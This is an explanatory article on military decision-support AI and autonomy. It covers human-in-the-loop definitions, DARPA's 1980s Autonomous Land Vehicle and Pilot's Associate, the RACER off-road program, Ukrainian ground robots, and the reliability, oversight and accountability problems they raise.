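# Military decision-support AI in autonomous land vehicles, pilot aids and battle management: reliability, human oversight and accountability

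## What military decision-support AI is and where it is used

Military decision-support AI is software that gathers, interprets or ranks information, or recommends an action, for a member of the armed forces who formally makes the decision. Analysts use it to sift satellite images and intercepted messages, staff officers use it to compare plans, and pilots use it to handle more data than they have time to read. Autonomous systems are closely related, but they select and carry out some of their own actions after a person has started them. One example is a vehicle that drives itself to a point on a map. Decision-support and autonomous systems share most of their technology and many of their faults, and sometimes changing a setting turns one into the other.

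Armed forces have had decision-support software since the 1970s. The large-scale effort to make it intelligent began with *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA chose three test cases: a self-driving land vehicle, an aid for fighter pilots, and a battle management system for an aircraft carrier and its escorts. Battle management means tracking one's own and opposing forces and using that information to assign forces and weapons.

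### The steps of a military decision

In air defence, for example, a radar picks up echoes (sense). Software joins successive echoes into a track, a running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity, and labels the object friendly, hostile or unknown (interpret). It then estimates where the aircraft will be in two minutes (predict) and proposes a launcher to fire at it (recommend). An officer approves (authorise) and the launcher fires (act). If the software labels a friendly aircraft hostile, the result can be fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, even if every later step works correctly.

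Officers often describe decision-making using US colonel John Boyd's loop: observe, orient, decide, act. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) places decision-support software in the first three stages. It helps to split "decide" into recommending and authorising, because software can recommend an action while authorising it formally remains with a person. Real decisions are messier than these stages suggest. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes the route to using force as a series of interdependent decisions by many people, some of whom make their choices while the system is still being designed.

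DARPA's three designs took over different steps.

| Step | Self-driving vehicle | Pilot aid | Battle management system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Imaging sensors on the vehicle | Aircraft systems and incoming messages | Data from across the battle group |
| Interpret | Finds roads, obstacles and landmarks | Diagnoses faults and tracks changing threats | Maps both sides' forces and lists possible enemy intentions |
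| Predict | Expects landmarks along the route | Detects early signs of a malfunction | Simulates the outcome of each option |
| Recommend | Little need: the software picks its own route | Puts information before the pilot | Ranks the options and gives reasons |
| Authorise | A person sets the destination and limits beforehand | The pilot, at the time or by prior arrangement | The commander picks an option |
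| Act | Steers and controls speed | Does routine chores and prearranged actions; the pilot fights | Writes and sends out the plan; crews carry it out |

The most important row is "authorise". The vehicle's operator gives permission before the machine has sensed anything, so the operator cannot know what it will meet. The carrier's commander decides late and with a great deal of information, but nearly all of it has passed through the software. The pilot falls between the two, and can agree on the ground to an action that the aid will take in the air. DARPA's example was an aid that changes the sensitivity of the flight controls to a setting the pilot prefers when a wing is damaged in combat.

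### In the loop, on the loop

A human is *in the loop* if they must approve each action before it happens, and *on the loop* if they supervise a system that acts unless they stop it. The power to stop an action is of little use without time to use it. *Warfare* (2026) cites the US Navy's Phalanx system and Israel's Iron Dome as weapons that may allow human control but operate too fast for a person to monitor and react. On that account, the difference between having a human on the loop and having one out of the loop is a matter of degree.

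Sources define the labels differently. In *Warfare*, "semi-autonomous" means on-the-loop. The Pentagon uses the term for weapons that engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates this with having a human *in* the loop. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. This includes weapons with a supervising operator, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported when the department reissued its policy, Directive 3000.09. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the political scientist Michael Horowitz complains that officials often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that he says the directive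 doesn't contain. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

If a decision-support system mistakes a civilian for a combatant, someone has to believe the output and act on it before anyone is hurt. An autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake attacks unless something intervenes. Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk indirect and the second direct. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, points out in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, and may not even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The user of a decision-support system does choose them, at least formally.

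The same system can be a decision-support tool or an autonomous weapon, depending on how it is used. The US Patriot air-defence missile, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the same hardware engages by itself. Just Security cites Anduril, a US arms maker that markets its Altius drones with an operator "on the loop", although its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, orders and rules of engagement (the orders that state when and how a force may use weapons) can determine which kind of system it is. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) likewise treats autonomy as a spectrum and finds no accepted test for a "fully autonomous" weapon. The mode in use and the time available to the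 operator are therefore better evidence of the degree of human control than the product's name.

### Expert systems, learned models and language models

In 1983, DARPA was counting on expert systems, programs that reason with if-then rules written down from human specialists. For example, a rule might tell the system to warn of a leak if the engine temperature is rising and the oil pressure is falling. The rules are kept separate from the rest of the program, so a person can read them, change one, and ask the system which of them led to a conclusion. But writing them is slow. *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), a report by the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's outside advisers, estimated that until recently each rule had cost about $1,000 to build, and that a real life-or-death system might need 10,000 of them.

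A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data. For example, developers give the program thousands of labelled pictures of tanks and lorries, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its answers match the labels. This works for tasks that nobody knows how to write rules for, such as recognising a half-hidden vehicle. The drawback is that the model has no written rules for people to read. The ICRC warned in its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that users may find it difficult or even impossible to understand why such a system produced a given output.

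Developers train language models on very large amounts of text to summarise, translate and draft documents and to answer questions. Their makers advertise them to armed forces for briefings and reports, and Blanchard and Bruun cite a US company that went further, promoting a chatbot for choosing the munition to destroy a given target. A wrong answer from a language model can be as fluent as a right one, which makes it harder to spot than a garbled radar display.

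Many products combine these methods. MetaConstellation, from the US software company Palantir, takes in data from satellites, radars and social media posts. According to Wood and colleagues, learned models pick out vehicles in the images and names in the text, rules written by the user trigger alerts, and an analyst can ask it questions in plain English. Each part can fail in its own way, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the AI" in such a product is reliable.

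*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that most military decision-support AI is still in development but that some has reached the field. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on one such product, the Maven Smart System, to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. Blanchard and Bruun sort the targeting uses by phase. Software already nominates and ranks targets, follows them during a mission and helps assess the damage afterwards, but its use to set a campaign's overall goals is probably still mostly aspirational. Autonomous weapons fall only within the mission phase. The ICRC notes that several armed forces have long used computers to estimate how many civilians an attack may kill, and that commanders treat the estimate as one source of information among others.

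### What DARPA proposed in 1983

DARPA's plan, dated 28 October 1983, estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. DARPA chose the three applications to involve all three services: the land vehicle suited the Army, the pilot aid the Air Force and the carrier system the Navy. It also wanted problems demanding enough to "pull" research on vision, speech, expert systems and faster chips. Of the $295 million planned for the first three years, more than half was to go to this underlying technology and $48 million, about a sixth, to the military applications.

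DARPA set steep targets. It imagined a reconnaissance vehicle that could cross up to 50 km of country at speeds of up to 60 km/h, planning its route from a digital map and correcting the plan as its sensors found obstacles. The navigation software alone would need about 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 a second, while expert systems of the day averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The Pilot's Associate was to take spoken commands in a cockpit with noise of up to 115 decibels, learn its own pilot's preferences and pass some of what it learned to other aircraft. The carrier system would need about 20,000 rules. It was to generate courses of action (proposed sequences of military steps for achieving a commander's aim), simulate each one, and score the results on protection of friendly forces, damage to the enemy and compliance with the rules of engagement. After each phase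 of a battle, it would revise its own rules based on what had happened.

DARPA used the example of a radar in a recent conflict to show why existing computers were inadequate. Its designers had meant it to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre, but the opposing side owned the same radar and found a way to beat it. Four aircraft approached as a group and split off in four different directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept aiming at the centroid, the average position of the four, where there were soon no aircraft. It jittered around that point until it had lost every track.

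The remedy was logically simple, but the troops at the radar sites could not program it into the machine. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write a fix, test it and have it flown out, which took several days even when they rushed. DARPA argued that an expert system would have adapted sooner, because people can change its rules quickly. A new rule would have shortened the programming, but people would still have had to notice the failure, work out its cause and check that the rule broke nothing else. Learned models have a similar problem. The ICRC observes that an enemy who changes tactics can make the training data out of date, and the model may then need retraining.

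DARPA wrote that commanders "remain particularly concerned" about autonomous systems in the passage from peace to hostilities, when rules of engagement may change quickly. Within a week, a force may go from firing only in self-defence to firing at anything in a given zone, and then back again after a ceasefire. Unlike a sentry, who can be told the new order, a machine launched under the old one goes on applying it until somebody changes the software. In the same passage, DARPA gave defence against nuclear missiles as an extreme case, where the speed required would probably force almost complete reliance on automation even though the factors in the decision would be very complex and hard to predict.

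The Defense Science Board reviewed the plan a year later and approved of the three test cases, but cautioned that nobody yet knew exactly how to do the vision, speech and battlefield interpretation they required. Its members disagreed about whether autonomous vehicles would be much use in combat. The board wrote that "Computers are decision-aids, not weapons", but DARPA had separated the two less clearly. It had counted cruise missiles and some "smart" munitions among its autonomous systems and listed weapons delivery as a possible job for the land vehicle. The program ran until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Parts of it worked, but it fell short of the general machine intelligence it had aimed for.

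### Reliability, oversight and accountability

*Reliability* means that a system works as intended for a given time in a given environment. Vision software that follows a road faultlessly in dry weather but loses it when puddles reflect the sky is reliable only in the first environment. Engineers look for such failures through verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that the specification suits the system's real use).

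*Oversight* is a person's ability to notice an error and stop it in time. Suppose an officer approves a target recommended on a screen without opening the drone footage, which shows children in the yard. The officer was in the loop but missed the error. This mistake comes from what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. The ICRC fears that a person under pressure becomes a "human rubber stamp".

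*Accountability* means being required to explain a decision and to face consequences for it. The ICRC holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement, whatever software they used. Suppose a missile hits a clinic that a database still listed as a barracks. The analyst who made the entry left years ago, the software company blames the data, and the commander trusted the display. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about, but the doctrine is hard to apply when no subordinate committed a crime. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when nobody foresaw or controlled a machine's behaviour and nobody seems fairly to blame for the harm. Several people could have checked the clinic's entry, so the main difficulty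 may be dividing the blame among them rather than finding someone to blame.

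## How self-driving military vehicles find their way and where they fail

Many times a second, a self-driving vehicle measures its surroundings, works out where it is, labels the ground ahead, scores each patch for difficulty, picks a path, and controls the steering, throttle and brakes. On public roads, kerbs, lane markings and detailed maps make most of these steps easier. Off-road ground lacks these aids, and DARPA's *Pushing the edge of what's possible for off-road autonomy* (2025) calls it "significantly more unpredictable". *AlphaTruck* (2026), which presents a rugged one-fifth-scale off-road truck, adds that satellite positioning and radio often fail there, so the vehicle has to carry all its software and computers on board.

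| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light, laser and radar reflections, wheel turns, accelerations | Images, distances, motion readings |
| Positioning | Motion readings, satellite signals, landmarks | Estimated position and heading |
| Terrain classification | Images and distances | A label for each patch of ground, such as track, grass, rock or water |
| Cost map | Labels, slopes, position | A grid in which each square has a score for how hard or risky it is to cross |
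| Route planning | Cost map and destination | A path |
| Motion control | Path, current speed and position | Steering, throttle and brake commands |

An early error carries through to the final action, as with a mislabelled aircraft in air defence. If the software labels a pond as a track, the vehicle may drive into the pond.

### Sensing and positioning

The test vehicles in RACER, DARPA's recent off-road driving program, have several lidars (sensors that time laser pulses to measure distance), stereo and infrared cameras, radar and motion sensors, according to Army Technology. They need this mix because each sensor has its own weaknesses. Dust thrown up by a lead vehicle reflects laser pulses and can look like a wall. Still water reflects the pulses away, so a pond may appear as a gap in the lidar data, while the camera records a reflection of the sky. Radar works through dust but gives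 a coarser picture.

Without satellite signals, a vehicle can estimate its position by dead reckoning, which means adding up wheel turns and changes of heading from a known starting point. Errors accumulate with distance, so an error of 1% puts the estimate 50 m out after 5 km. Wheels spinning in mud add to the error because the system counts distance the vehicle has not covered. Software can correct the drift by matching landmarks to a map, but not where there are no landmarks or shelling has destroyed them.

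### Terrain, cost and route

Tall grass and a low stone wall can produce similar lidar readings, so software that relies on shape alone will stop at both. Developers therefore train models on images so that the software treats grass as something to drive through, but the vehicle may then hit a stump hidden in the grass. Carnegie Mellon University's *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (2022) describes a driverless all-terrain vehicle crossing a field of high grass while avoiding trees, ditches and lakes, at speeds that left little time and information for making decisions.

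The cost map turns the labels into numbers. Suppose a vehicle can reach its goal by 300 m of dirt track or by a 120 m short cut through tall grass, and the developers have scored track at 1 per metre and grass at 2. The track totals 300 and the grass 240, so the planner takes the short cut, which has the lower total. If they had scored grass at 3, the short cut would total 360 and the vehicle would stay on the track. The score for grass is partly a guess about how often grass hides a ditch, and in a new region the guess may be badly wrong. The planner also has little information about ground beyond sensor range, so it can follow low-scoring squares into a gully with no exit.

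A map of this kind contains nothing about the enemy, so flat, firm ground scores well even if someone has buried a mine in it. An enemy with a similar map can also easily anticipate a planner that always picks the best-scoring path. *Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Lessons Learned* (Blackburn, Laird and Everett, 2001), a US Navy report that drew on more than 50 specialists, notes that operators want to predict what their robot will do, but an enemy who can also predict it can prepare for it.

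### Control and the lost radio link

Control software compares the planned path with the vehicle's actual motion and corrects the difference. A common method, model predictive control, simulates the next few seconds for different steering commands and applies the best one. The simulation relies on assumptions about grip, but grip can change within a few metres as gravel gives way to wet clay. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) tested such a controller on a full-size off-road vehicle, the Polaris MRZR, including a run at 5 m/s (18 km/h). The vehicle had satellite positioning accurate to about 4 cm and was given a complete model of the terrain and obstacles before it set off, so the experiment tested control but not the harder job of finding obstacles.

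When the radio link fails, a purely remote-controlled vehicle is stranded. A self-driving one can still act, but somebody has to decide beforehand what it should do. It can stop and wait, which leaves it in the open. It can go back to where the link last worked, over ground where the enemy may have seen it. Or it can carry on under orders that may be out of date. Waiting is sensible for a truck full of spare batteries, but it may be fatal for a wounded soldier being brought back.

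Blackburn and colleagues concluded in 2001 that communications were unreliable, partly because an enemy is likely to jam them, and that the most useful robots would need the least from their operators. They also distinguished automatic behaviour from autonomy. An automatic response works in the conditions its programmers planned for, but nobody can list every exception in advance.

### Why perception range limits speed

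A vehicle can safely drive only as fast as it can stop within the distance it can see. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2μg)

where v is the speed, t is the delay between an obstacle coming into view and the brakes taking hold, μ is the friction between tyres and ground, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The first term is the distance covered during the delay and the second is the distance covered while braking.

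With a delay of half a second and a friction coefficient of 0.4, which is plausible for loose dirt, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s (36 km/h) travels 5 m before it brakes and 13 m while braking, about 18 m in total. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) it travels 10 m and then 51 m, for a total of 61 m, so doubling the speed more than triples the stopping distance. Faster computers that halved the delay would save only 5 m at the higher speed. Grip matters more. If the friction coefficient drops to 0.2, the vehicle moving at 10 m/s needs about 30 m to stop instead of 18 m.

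Seeing a hazard from 61 m is difficult, particularly if it is a hole. If a sensor is mounted 2 m above flat ground and a 1 m wide ditch lies 20 m away, the line of sight over the near edge meets the far wall 10 cm below the rim. From 60 m, that depth shrinks to 3 cm, and the software has to recognise a ditch from that strip of earth. *AlphaTruck* aims for 6–10 m/s, which by the same formula requires a clear view of about 8–18 m. The 60 km/h that DARPA wanted in 1983 would require about 44 m.

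### The Autonomous Land Vehicle, 1984–1988

The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV), one of DARPA's three test cases, ran into many of these problems on a paved road. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002) describes the project in detail. The aerospace company Martin Marietta put a fibreglass box 3 m high on an eight-wheeled chassis and mounted a video camera on top. Software from the University of Maryland found the edges of the road in each image. A second program checked the result against earlier images and plotted a path, and a third steered the vehicle.

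In May 1985 the ALV followed a road near Denver for 1,016 m in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. It drove 870 m, about 85%, under visual control. For the rest it relied on stored data, which the rules allowed for up to a quarter of the course. The software produced 238 models of the road, one every four and a half seconds, and the vehicle moved more than 4 m between models. In Roland and Shiman's words, "it moved faster than it could see". Six months later, with a laser range finder added, it passed a harder demonstration that required 10 km/h on a straight road and allowed no blind driving.

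The vehicle's performance changed from day to day. In autumn, the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the tarmac and confused the vision software. Tree shadows, asphalt patches and dirt tracked onto the road by heavy vehicles also confused it. The engineers needed different programs for different roads. One treated the road as flat, so it was quick but failed on hills. Another handled hills but not curves, and a third handled both but ran too slowly on the onboard computers. When the engineers added a mount that turned the camera into bends, the vehicle swerved from side to side until it left the road.

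DARPA had added demonstrations to the schedule, and the press came to watch. Martin Marietta responded by building what the next demonstration required. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance software worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a parking lot. A visitor who watched the vehicle steer round an obstacle on the demonstration road could not have known about this limitation.

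The best result came away from the road. In the summer of 1987, a team from Hughes, an electronics and aerospace company, used the ALV to test its own planning software. The vehicle chose a cross-country route from a digital map and its sensors and drove around gullies, bushes, rock outcrops and steep slopes. Roland and Shiman call it the first time that an autonomous vehicle had done so. That November the ALV reached 20 km/h on the road, averaged 14 km/h, and steered around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h. (The Good Science Project, in an essay on the same program, puts the 20 km/h demonstrations in 1986.)

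A review panel visited the site the day after the November demonstration. One member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, complained that the project was "too much demo-driven", and DARPA dropped the remaining milestones. The Army had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle, and one officer objected that the test vehicle was huge, slow and white. DARPA cancelled the program in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

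Carnegie Mellon kept developing its own vehicles, which it could test slowly and without an audience. By 1991 its researchers had concluded that no single vision system would handle every kind of road, let alone open country. According to the Good Science Project, one of their vehicles drove itself for 98% of a trip from Washington to San Diego in 1995, but it could not handle new asphalt without painted stripes at night in Kansas.

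### RACER, 2021–2026

RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) began in 2021 to produce driving software that would work on any suitably equipped vehicle. Army Technology reports that in one early experiment, teams completed more than 55 driverless runs of about 6–18 km at speeds of up to 40 km/h. The ALV had reached half that speed on tarmac. For the second phase, DARPA (2023) asked for twice the first phase's target speeds, longer courses and fewer human interventions. DARPA also moved the software from a vehicle the size of a beach buggy to a 12-ton tracked one (*RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion*, DARPA, 2024).

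Soldiers took part in the last trials. In October 2025, an Army engineer brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, fitted the 12-ton vehicle with a rocket-propelled line of explosives, which clears a lane through a minefield. In November, a cavalry regiment sent the smaller vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a mock battle in California. According to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), the software drives without satellite positioning or mapped routes, and slows down when its assessment of what lies ahead is uncertain. The program's manager, Stuart Young, said that retraining it for new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks. This is an advantage for a force that has just arrived somewhere unfamiliar, but somebody still has to check the retrained model before soldiers rely on it.

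DARPA's closing account describes navigation "without human intervention" but gives no speeds, distances driven or number of failed runs. As with the ALV, a successful demonstration shows that a vehicle can do something but may reveal little about how often it will. The usual measure is the number of interventions over a given distance, which depends on what the testers count as an intervention. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) counts an intervention when the robot is about to drive into dangerous terrain, or when it commits to a route that it can complete only by doubling back. The operator then drives the robot to a point just past the mistake while the timer keeps running. The paper's five courses totaled little more than 1.5 km of driving.

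In such a test, someone is watching and ready to take over. Fifteen kilometres inside enemy territory, there may be nobody watching and no working link, so an error that would delay the vehicle by a minute on the test course could lead to its loss.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine uses ground robots on a far larger scale, but humans drive most of them remotely over a radio or satellite link. The Defence Ministry counted 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The total leaves out failures because units log only successful missions, and units have a reason to overreport because each logged mission earns them points to spend on equipment.

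Ground robots are used mostly for transport. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that about 95% of robot tasks in one assault brigade are logistics or evacuation, and 2% are combat. The robots cover the last few kilometres to the front, where aerial drones destroy lorries and kill people on foot. The brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. This is far from typical, since robots account for at most 0.3% of medical evacuations across Ukraine, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026).

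In autumn 2026 the Lava regiment of Ukraine's National Guard reported the first combat supply run by a robot that mostly drove itself. *93% of route without operator*, from the news site Censor.NET, says the robot covered 93% of a 20 km route without operator control and a person drove the other 1.4 km. UA.News reported no operator intervention at all, which the regiment's figure contradicts. Another robot had already driven the route and scanned it with lidar to build a 3D model. The supply robot followed this model and used its cameras to detect the road, its edges and any obstacles.

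Scanning the route first removes much of the difficulty that RACER set out to solve. It makes sense on a supply route that a unit uses every night, but a robot has to survive the trip once before a self-driving run can start, and a shell may crater the road between the two runs. The 93% comes from one run over a prepared route, so it is weak evidence of how the robot would do on unscanned ground.

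Driving skill accounts for only a small part of a robot's chances of survival. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026), a unit commander says that robots near the city of Kupiansk once lasted 12–15 missions but now last three or four. If those are averages, the chance of losing a robot on any one mission has risen from about 7–8% to 25–33%. The commander blames small explosive drones and mines, and no terrain classifier would prevent those losses. Robots cost between $1,000 and $64,000 each, according to UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*, which cites the Associated Press and quotes a platoon commander as saying that the cost is significant when three or four are destroyed in a week.

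Units accept such losses because they would otherwise have to send people. Bidochko describes a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots were destroyed trying to reach him before a seventh completed a 64 km trip and brought him out.

Figures for Russian losses are less certain. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says its forces hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 alone, but the General Staff's total since 2022 is 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The figures may conflict because the two bodies count differently, since a robot hit by drones can sometimes be repaired.

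### One operator, several vehicles

Driving a robot by remote control takes hours of concentration, and a single mistake can end the mission, according to the Lava regiment's corps in Interfax-Ukraine's *“Лава” вперше в історії провела успішну місію НРК під керуванням штучного інтелекту*. Self-driving software is meant to relieve the operator. Andrii Kopach, who commands Lava's robot battalion, said in the same announcement that the operator "stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher", and that the goal is to have one dispatcher for several vehicles. In the previous section's terms, the person moves from in the loop to on the loop, at least for the driving.

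If each vehicle needed help 7% of the time, independently of the others, two or more would need the dispatcher at once roughly 4% of the time with five vehicles and 15% with ten. But their problems will probably often coincide, because jamming, heavy rain or a drone attack can affect every vehicle on a route. The dispatcher may therefore have nothing to do for an hour and then face five emergencies at once.

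The dispatcher also has to know which vehicle needs help. Software that measures its own uncertainty can stop the vehicle and alert the dispatcher when it detects a strange shape in the road, but it won't send an alert if it has labelled a pond as a track with high confidence. A dispatcher who is watching another screen may not notice the mistake until the vehicle has stopped moving. Reducing requests for help is therefore not enough to make a larger fleet safe, because the vehicles may still be making just as many mistakes.

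### When the vehicle is armed

Armed robots in Ukraine are still largely remote-controlled. In the summer of 2025, two Russian soldiers surrendered to robots and drones whose operator was miles away, the unit's commander told Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (*‘Robots don’t bleed’*, 2026). The surrender depended on a person seeing raised hands on a screen and holding fire. A vehicle that has lost its link can still drive itself to a safe place, but letting it keep shooting is a very different decision. Designers can let the software drive but keep the weapon locked unless an operator commands it to fire.

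Keeping them apart does not guarantee careful decisions about firing. An operator with one armed robot can follow its approach and see who is nearby, but an operator with five may switch to a robot's camera only when it reports a target, and then has to judge the scene without having watched it develop. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) notes that the operator sees through a camera close to the ground, while a drone overhead shows the wider situation. The article also reports Russian claims that Ukraine sent 28 armed robots into one attack near Lyman and lost them, which Ukraine has not confirmed. A force that size would need either a large team of operators or considerable trust in the software. Some armed robots already have software that helps with aiming. According to Bidochko, a robot that landed from an unmanned boat on the Kinburn Spit in July 2026 had a machine gun with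 AI-assisted targeting.

How long an armed robot lasts depends heavily on where it is. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, relays an army claim that one robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. Kopach, in LB.ua's *Ударні НРК на фронті* (2026), expects robots with gun turrets to survive a few hours on most of the front, or a day at best, unless the terrain hides them. Kopach says reaching the front is the hardest part of the mission because the robots may have to drive 20–40 km past mines and ambushes.

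Other robots are themselves weapons. In one attack in Kupiansk, operators more than 40 km away drove two robots carrying explosives at a building occupied by Russian soldiers, one into the house and the other to the entrance of a shelter. Kopach told 24 Канал's *Коли роботи з ШІ зможуть самі нищити окупантів* that luck and the weather had helped a great deal. Because people were driving, someone could check that it was the right house. If software drives such a robot, driving it is largely the same as firing it, and a positioning error of 20 m that would leave a supply robot in a hedge could send the explosives into the house next door.

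## How pilot aids advise, take over and fail

A mistake by a fighter's software can kill the pilot, whereas a unit that loses a supply robot can send another. Fighters travel at several hundred metres a second, so the pilot may have only a second or two to check what the software proposes. Designers have given pilot aids very different amounts of authority. DARPA mainly wanted the Pilot's Associate, one of its three test cases, to advise. Collision-avoidance software in today's F-16 fighters takes the controls for a few seconds and then gives them back. On the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in the uncrewed jets that accompany fighters, software flies whole manoeuvres. Pilots have to decide earlier whether to trust software that does more by itself.

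### The Pilot's Associate

Companies began building the Pilot's Associate in 1986. According to the Good Science Project, DARPA gave Lockheed $13.2 million for an air-to-air version and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million for an air-to-ground one. Both companies agreed to cover half the development costs because they hoped for an advantage in bidding for the next fighter.

Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, describe five cooperating expert systems. Banks was the Air Force's chief engineer on the project and Lizza was its program manager. One system assessed the situation outside the aircraft, and another assessed the aircraft's health. A tactics planner responded to immediate threats, and a mission planner worked out how those threats affected the plan the pilot had been briefed on. The fifth system handled communication with the pilot.

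Each expert system had its own objective, and when Lockheed combined them, they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. For example, a tactics planner might recommend a hard turn at full power to escape a missile while a mission planner recommended saving fuel. Both recommendations could be correct under each system's own rules, but a pilot with a missile approaching has no time to work out which one to follow.

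Lockheed's answer was to infer what the pilot was trying to do and drop any advice that didn't serve that aim. Its engineers built a plan-and-goal graph, a network that links each action to the plans it might belong to, and each plan to a goal. Rouse and Hammer illustrate it with landing gear in *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*. A pilot who raises the gear may be climbing after take-off, abandoning a landing to try again, cycling gear that has failed to lock, or preparing to land on the aircraft's belly. The system chooses among these explanations using rules attached to the links. For instance, a belly landing is a sensible explanation only if no more than one of the three gear legs works after several attempts. Other links rule out incompatible plans or list the information each plan requires, so that a normal landing brings up the airport's map and radio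 frequencies.

Pilots can have reasons for their actions that the rules don't cover. A pilot may leave the gear down after take-off because the hydraulics are failing and the aircraft has to land at once, and a simple rule would report this as a mistake. Rouse and Hammer also warn against confusing what a pilot should do with what the pilot is doing. A rule that infers a low-thrust landing from engine damage will fail to recognise one that a pilot is practising with healthy engines.

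In March 1988, Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulated cockpit. The software dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan, advised the pilot on evading a threat and released flares. It needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight, so advice due in 5 seconds would have taken 30 seconds. The planners expected faster computers to close the gap, so nobody considered this a failure. Computing did progress about as fast as they had hoped.

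Faster computers could not supply knowledge that the designers had left out. Rouse and Hammer played back a recorded mission to a retired Air Force pilot with 5,000 flying hours, who already knew the system well, and asked about anything on the displays that looked wrong. They found 22 problems in 37 minutes. Only one was a badly chosen number, even though the software had more than 500 information requirements with five to ten settings each. Most of the others were omissions. The software could not represent the pilot's need to see certain friendly aircraft or the next part of the route. It also switched to a side view for every missile evasion, regardless of whether the missile came from the ground or from high altitude. One pilot and one mission were too few to estimate how often such gaps occur, but the test showed that they were easy to find.

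Lockheed and the Air Force had hoped to have the system in aircraft within about three years of the 1988 demonstration, but by 1991 this was clearly not going to happen. According to the Good Science Project, the software could not recognise certain manoeuvres and predict where they would leave the aircraft in relation to each other. Banks and Lizza wrote that research had not yet supplied the ways to reason under uncertainty, models of the pilot and development tools that the design needed, and that techniques for verifying and validating such systems were also lacking. *Verification and validation testing of the Pilot's Associate* (Geddes, 1991) describes the Lockheed team's test plan, which ranged from simulated combat and tests of single components to trials with pilots. But testers can only score advice if they know what good advice would have been, and two experienced pilots may disagree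 about that.

### What helicopter crews accepted

The US Army applied the idea in its Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million program for a future attack and scout helicopter. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes how part of the software rearranged the displays to suit what the two-person crew was doing. When an unexpected enemy appeared, the software replaced route markings on the map with threat symbols, zoomed in on the area, and moved pop-up windows away from anything important.

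This software also had to infer the crew's intentions, but it displayed its inferences on four small lit buttons on each pilot's instrument panel. The buttons showed the current phase of the mission, the pilot's task, the copilot's task and the software's task. If an inference was wrong, the pilot could press the button and correct it.

In February and March 1998, eight pilots in four crews flew simulated missions after about 25 hours of training each. They flew both with and without the associate, using the same advanced sensors and conventional automation, so the comparison isolated the associate's effect. Their average workload score on a standard questionnaire was 46 with the associate, down from 57 without it. Three of the four display functions met the developers' preset target of 3.5 out of 5 for usefulness. The pilots reported overriding the software between "seldom" and "now and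 then". It sometimes set up the cockpit for a fight when they meant to fly past the threat. None of the pilots turned off any of the functions, although they could have.

These results show that eight pilots liked the software, but not that it helped them do their job better. They rated themselves about half a point more effective on a five-point scale, but their answers to a separate question about their own performance showed no significant difference, and the developers were still analysing the objective data. The simulator also left out the function that would have divided tasks between the crew and the software.

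Pilots will accept an aid that makes mistakes. In this case the mistakes were easy to see and reverse, and the pilots rated the software as almost always predictable. A pilot can correct a map at the wrong scale by pressing a button, but software that moves the aircraft has much less room for error.

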